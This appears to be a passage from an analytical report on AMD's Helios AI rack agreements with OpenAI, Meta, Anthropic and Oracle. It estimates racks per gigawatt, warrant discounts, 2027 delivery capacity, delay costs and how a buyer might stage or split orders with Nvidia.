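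In the same report, AMD listed only $222 million of revenue still to come under contracts originally meant to last more than a year. Meta's first gigawatt is worth many billions of dollars, so AMD must have left it out, perhaps because it treats the individual orders as shorter contracts. The gigawatt agreements had therefore not given AMD a large multi-year order book in the accounting sense.

Adding up the table could also count some GPUs twice. OpenAI and Meta can earn their shares by buying through authorised third parties, so GPUs in another company's cloud could count towards their totals, but Su ruled out any overlap between the OpenAI and Meta agreements.

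AMD has announced when the first gigawatts start but not when they finish. The warrants give a rough outer limit, since OpenAI's expires in October 2030 and Meta's in February 2031. If OpenAI finished its first gigawatt at the end of 2027, it would have to buy the other five at about 1.8 GW a year to earn all its shares in time.

### How many racks are in a gigawatt

The conversion is one division:

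number of racks = gigawatts × 1,000,000 ÷ kilowatts per rack

At an illustrative 250 kW per rack, a gigawatt is 4,000 racks, or 288,000 GPUs. The published maximum for a Helios rack is 246 kW, which would leave only 4 kW per rack for cooling, storage and electrical losses, although people often say that round figures like 250 kW include these overheads.

AMD doesn't specify in its announcements whether a gigawatt means the power of the chips, the racks or the whole site. The Meta filing refers to a "gigawatt equivalent" of GPU products, which suggests that the companies are counting the power of the equipment rather than the buildings. The table gives the result for each reading, using the same allowances for cooling and other equipment as the earlier 10 MW hall example.

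| What the gigawatt measures | Power per Helios rack | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone, at up to 2,500 W each | 180 kW | 5,560 | 400,000 |
| Complete racks | 246 kW | 4,070 | 293,000 |
| Whole site, efficient cooling (PUE of 1.12) | 306 kW | 3,270 | 235,000 |
| Whole site, average cooling (PUE of 1.5) | 410 kW | 2,440 | 176,000 |

The highest count is more than twice the lowest, so an announced gigawatt figure is a poor guide to how much computing a customer will get. A buyer's contract should state the number of racks, the GPU model and the maximum power of each rack.

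Oracle's first deployment is given in GPUs, so converting it to racks takes no guesswork. At 72 GPUs per rack, 50,000 GPUs fill about 694 racks. These would draw 171 MW themselves and need about 213 MW at an efficient site, or about a fifth of a gigawatt.

The table is less accurate for Meta, whose smaller custom GPU probably draws less power. Meta would then get more GPUs per gigawatt but less computing from each. The table doesn't apply to the later gigawatts that OpenAI and Meta may buy, because most of that capacity will use newer products in different racks.

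At the press estimate of $5.25 million per rack, 4,000 racks would cost $21 billion. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, told analysts in February to expect "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from Meta. That is consistent with $21 billion but would also fit a figure well below or above it, so this is only a rough check on the rack count.

### How a warrant works as a discount

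OpenAI and Meta each have a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Each company can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece once it has earned them. Each warrant equals about 10% of the 1,632 million AMD shares that existed in June 2026, and Filings Digest's *The Chip-Tier Verdict* (2026) puts the two together at about 20%. If they bought all these shares, OpenAI and Meta would together own about 16% of the company, because the new shares would enlarge the total.

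Meta and OpenAI receive the shares in stages. Meta's first portion vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt, and further portions vest as Meta's purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels, the last of which is $600. Meta must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant. OpenAI's warrant is similar. Neither company had earned any shares by 27 June 2026.

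The value of the discount depends on AMD's share price:

discount = shares earned × share price ÷ price of the GPUs

Suppose a customer pays $21 billion for a gigawatt and earns a sixth of its warrant, or 26.7 million shares. One analyst's estimate that Meta's warrant was worth roughly $30 billion suggests that AMD's share price was around $188 in February. At that price, the customer's shares are worth $5 billion, in effect a 24% discount. If the customer held them until the price reached $600, they would be worth $16 billion, or 76% of what it paid.

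Under US accounting rules, a company normally treats shares it gives to a customer as a reduction in the selling price. In the example, AMD would collect $21 billion in cash but report about $16 billion of revenue. The reduction is generally based on the warrant's value when it was granted, so a later rise in the share price wouldn't reduce revenue further. That rise can still affect profit, because AMD is classing the warrants as liabilities for now. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of AMD's November results call, reports a large non-cash adjustment for the warrants. The adjustment changes AMD's profit under standard accounting but not the adjusted profit AMD promotes.

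Under its deal with Anthropic, AMD will instead invest up to $5 billion in the company. AMD's June report lists conditional commitments of that size to an unnamed recipient through 2028. AMD would presumably receive a stake in return, so it wouldn't ordinarily deduct the money from revenue. At $21 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would pay for about 12% of the full 2 GW.

By June, AMD had also guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data-centre rent for commercial partners, which AMD would have to pay if they defaulted. It had promised to rent computing capacity from cloud companies for several years, either for its own use or to pass on to others. AMD named none of these companies, so it's unclear how much of this support goes to buyers of Helios.

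### Whether the deals overstate demand

Filings Digest calls the warrants vendor financing in the form of equity. Vendor financing means a supplier helps its customers pay for what it sells them. It can make demand look stronger than it is, because some customers would buy less, or nothing, without the help. If the supplier's share price falls, the warrants lose value and customers may order less.

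Vivek Arya of Bank of America raised this objection more bluntly on the February call. He calculated that AMD was giving Meta about $30 billion in stock in exchange for $30 billion to $35 billion of net income, and asked why AMD needed to give up 10% of its equity "if the product is so good." Another analyst asked whether Meta would have signed without the warrant.

Su replied that the deal would raise earnings per share, that Meta's engineers would improve AMD's future products and software, and that AMD wouldn't offer every customer such terms. She also argued that Meta gets the shares only if it buys from AMD and AMD's shareholders do well. That argument has some merit, since at $600 a share Meta's full warrant would be worth $96 billion, while AMD's existing shares would have gained more than $670 billion since February. But the price could also rise for reasons unrelated to Meta. Su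 didn't really answer the second analyst, because she said the MI450 would have done well anyway, but not that Meta would have ordered 6 GW of it.

Large customers have a reason to buy from AMD other than free shares. Prickett Morgan (2026) writes in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money* that the biggest cloud companies "desperately want an alternative" to Nvidia, to hold down its prices and reduce the risk of relying on one supplier. Oracle and Microsoft both have Helios racks running, and AMD's filing mentions no warrants for either.

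Both sides are partly right. The warrants don't create fake orders, since the customer has to pay for the GPUs before it earns any shares, and buying GPUs only to get the shares would be very expensive. But the 6 GW totals are poor evidence of what customers would buy at full price, so a forecaster should treat everything after the first gigawatts as an option.

Under the warrants, OpenAI and Meta earn shares by taking deliveries, which gives them another reason to keep their places in the queue. As a result, a smaller buyer will probably wait longer and pay more per rack.

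### Whether AMD can deliver 3 gigawatts in 2027

On the November results call, an analyst asked whether customers had the land and financing for roughly 3 GW of AMD deployments planned for 2027. Kovar reports that Su said AMD had planned the growth jointly with customers and that "we know where the GPUs are going in terms of which data centers". In the reply he quotes, Su covered land and power but did not confirm the 3 GW figure or address financing.

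The named agreements could account for all 3 GW if OpenAI and Meta each finished their first gigawatt in 2027 and Anthropic took one of its two gigawatts that year. This assumes that AMD could supply that much.

#### What the revenue forecast implies

AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, according to Eastmoney and 박. It also expects data-centre products to make up more than 80% of that year's revenue, compared with 64% in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026). The two figures are easy to confuse, but the second is a share of revenue and doesn't measure growth.

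AMD's revenue for 2026 should come to about $52 billion if the company meets its fourth-quarter forecast. Growth of 80% would bring 2027 revenue to $94 billion, and if data centres made up 80% of that, they would bring in $75 billion, including sales of server CPUs. AMD expects its AI products to overtake server CPUs only in the fourth quarter of 2026, so CPUs probably account for a little over half of this year's data-centre revenue, or about $18 billion. AMD expects server CPU sales to double, which would bring them to $36 billion and leave $39 billion for AI in 2027.

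| AMD's revenue per gigawatt | Deployments if total revenue grows 80% | Deployments if it grows 100% |
|---|---|---|
| $21 billion, the full press price of the racks | 1.9 GW | 2.3 GW |
| $16 billion, after the warrant discount in the example | 2.4 GW | 3.0 GW |
| $13 billion | 3.0 GW | 3.7 GW |

So 3 GW fits AMD's outlook only if the company grows well beyond 80% or earns much less per rack than the press estimate. It might earn less because it sells some customers only the GPUs and other chips, and a server maker collects the rest of the rack's price. Each extra $1 billion of CPU sales assumed for 2026 lowers the estimate of 2027 AI sales by $2 billion. Sales of other AI products, such as the MI350 series, would lower all the figures.

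#### Chips, memory and assembly

Su called supply conditions favourable in November, according to EconoTimes. But in Eastmoney's account of the same call, AMD's managers said demand exceeded supply and that they were working with suppliers of wafers, substrates, HBM and advanced packaging to expand output. They said AMD had obtained more supply since the summer but gave no quantities.

If the 3 GW is site power, it amounts to about 9,800 Helios racks, which would contain 706,000 GPUs and 8.5 million stacks of HBM4. Over four quarters, AMD would need an average of 2.1 million stacks a quarter. Nvidia's first $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales would amount to 3,000 to 4,300 racks, containing 1.7 to 2.5 million stacks. AMD would therefore have to obtain about as much HBM4 in an average quarter as Nvidia used for Vera Rubin in its first quarter of sales, while Nvidia was still buying.

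AMD has some ways around this. The MI455X's slower memory stacks should be easier to produce than Rubin's. Meta's custom GPU needs half as many stacks, and the new MI450X also has less memory. But none of these options helps with a shortage of TSMC's packaging, which every GPU still needs.

AMD's purchase commitments are weaker evidence than they first appear. In June it had committed to pay suppliers and others $17.4 billion for the rest of 2026 but only $5.5 billion for 2027. At a gross margin of 55%, $94 billion of sales would cost about $42 billion to produce, so the 2027 commitments covered at most about an eighth of that cost. But companies place many orders only a few quarters ahead, and the $17.4 billion was more than AMD needed for its sales in the second half of 2026, so some of it was probably for 2027. AMD's inventory also rose from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion in September,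 which Eastmoney attributes mainly to data-centre products.

Rack assembly may be the tightest limit. The earlier estimate from AMD's revenue forecast gave at most about 700 racks in the fourth quarter of 2026. The table starts from that optimistic figure and assumes output rises by the same number of racks every quarter.

| Racks shipped in 2027 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Year |
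|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 2 GW of site power | 1,070 | 1,450 | 1,820 | 2,190 | 6,530 |
| For 3 GW of site power | 1,400 | 2,100 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 9,800 |

To reach 3 GW, AMD and its manufacturers would have to double their output by spring and end the year at five times the starting rate. Nvidia appears to have shipped racks at a similar rate in autumn 2026, but with more experienced factories. Racks that leave the factory in December 2027 won't be running before 2028.

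#### Sites and grid connections

Knowing the sites lets AMD send racks to the ones that are ready, but it doesn't guarantee that a site will have electricity on time. Three gigawatts would fill 300 halls of 10 MW each, and AMD hasn't published a list of the sites or the dates of their grid connections.

AMD's spending suggests that it takes the problem of finding data-centre space seriously. After June it signed data-centre leases worth $9.5 billion that start in 2027 and 2028, in addition to the guarantees for its partners. Chip companies don't usually need to rent that much space. AMD may want it for its own work, but it could also be making sure that there is room to install its GPUs.

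About 2 GW looks like a sensible planning figure for 2027, though 3 GW is possible if assembly goes well. Anyone whose plans work only at 3 GW is relying on AMD's first rack-scale system to ramp up with few problems, which didn't happen with Nvidia's first.

### What a one-quarter slip costs

A late rack costs the buyer money even if they haven't paid for it yet, because the building stands idle. The example below uses the earlier 10 MW hall, which has room for 32 Helios racks, and the same cost assumptions, including $400,000 a year per rack for the building, staff and repairs. Running the hall costs about $16.9 million a quarter in total, including repayments on the racks.

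| What happens when all 32 racks are three months late | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|
| The hall stands empty | $3.2 million |
| The hall stands empty, and the buyer loses the profit from selling tokens at 25% above cost | $7.4 million |
| The buyer rents the same number of GPUs elsewhere at $5 an hour | $11.5 million |
| Added to any of these if the buyer paid for the racks in advance | $4.2 million |

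A company with existing users should worry about the rental case, in which it would pay $25.2 million for rented GPUs and save only $13.7 million in repayments and electricity. Leaving a site with a gigawatt of grid power empty for a quarter would cost about $330 million, or nearly $1.2 billion with rented replacements.

Based on these figures, a buyer could ask for a late-delivery payment of $1,100 per rack per day to cover the empty hall, or about $3,900 to cover renting. AMD or the server maker may refuse the higher figure, and a refusal would give some indication of how confident they are in the delivery date. Paying on acceptance instead of on shipment would avoid the last cost in the table.

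Opening the hall in stages reduces the exposure further, because the cooling equipment for racks without a firm date can wait.

### Planning an order

| Period | What a customer outside the first five could rely on | What it should leave out of its plans |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | a rack that already exists and has passed its factory test | any rack without a serial number |
| January to June 2027 | one rack for testing, and perhaps a dozen more by June | a full hall, or a training run with a deadline |
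| July to December 2027 | a larger delivery, if the contract has dates and late-delivery payments | racks based on the MI500 |

Many customers will want AMD's racks in the first half of 2027. Even on the 3 GW path, AMD would ship only about 3,500 racks in that period, or slightly more than a gigawatt of site power. OpenAI and Meta will still be working through their first gigawatts, Anthropic will be starting, and Oracle and Microsoft will want racks too. The server makers that supply ordinary companies will be building their first ones.

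A buyer with a 32-rack hall could therefore order in three steps. If the first rack arrived on 1 March, it would pass on 24 April, after two weeks of installation and the 40-day acceptance test described earlier. The buyer would then order 13 more for delivery in June and spend a week testing all 14 together. The remaining 18 would follow in the third quarter, and the hall would be in full service by about October. The contract should reserve the later racks at the start and let the buyer cancel them if the tests fail. Otherwise, even if every test succeeds, the buyer could have to wait behind other customers for the remaining racks.

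#### When to split the order with Nvidia

Delay alone may not justify avoiding Helios, because lower running costs could outweigh it. If Helios were 10% cheaper to run than Vera Rubin for the same output, the example hall would save about $1.7 million a quarter, or $34 million over five years. A one-quarter delay with rented replacements costs $11.5 million, so the racks would have to be about three quarters late to cancel out the savings. But the 10% is hypothetical, and a buyer who can't establish any saving from quotes and tests has no reason to accept the extra risk.

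Splitting an order between the two makes most sense when part of the work has a fixed date and the rest doesn't. The buyer would put the fixed part on Vera Rubin, with a firm commitment to that generation, and use Helios for inference that could start a few months late. It would also gain some bargaining power over both suppliers. But it would have to maintain two software systems and two sets of spare parts, which a company with only a few racks probably can't justify. That company should choose whichever supplier will guarantee a date.

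#### When to wait for the MI500

AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027, in a rack called Helios 500, and the MI600 in 2028. OpenAI intends to use the MI500. According to Eastmoney, AMD is tuning the MI500 with several leading AI companies for multi-gigawatt deployments, so those companies will presumably get the first racks.

If the MI500 reaches customers a year behind the first Helios, on the same timetable, most buyers won't have an accepted rack until 2028. Waiting suits a company whose data hall won't open until then. For a company whose hall is ready at the start of 2027, waiting a year would cost about $30 million in empty space and lost profit.

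If the MI500 is good enough that customers replace Helios after four years instead of five, Helios' cost per million tokens rises from $0.52 to $0.59 in the earlier calculation. A buyer can limit this by ordering only the Helios racks it needs in 2027 and leaving the rest of the hall for their successor, Helios 500. The buyer should first ask AMD for Helios 500's power, weight and cooling requirements, because a hall sized for 246 kW per rack may not support it.

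Whichever mix it chooses, the buyer needs a date by which it will stop waiting for Helios and order from Nvidia instead, early enough to allow for Nvidia's own delivery time. If Nvidia quotes six months and the hall must be working in October, the buyer has to decide by March to leave time for installation and testing. On the schedule above, its first Helios rack would only just have arrived by then, so a buyer that can't move the October deadline should place the Nvidia order for that work now.
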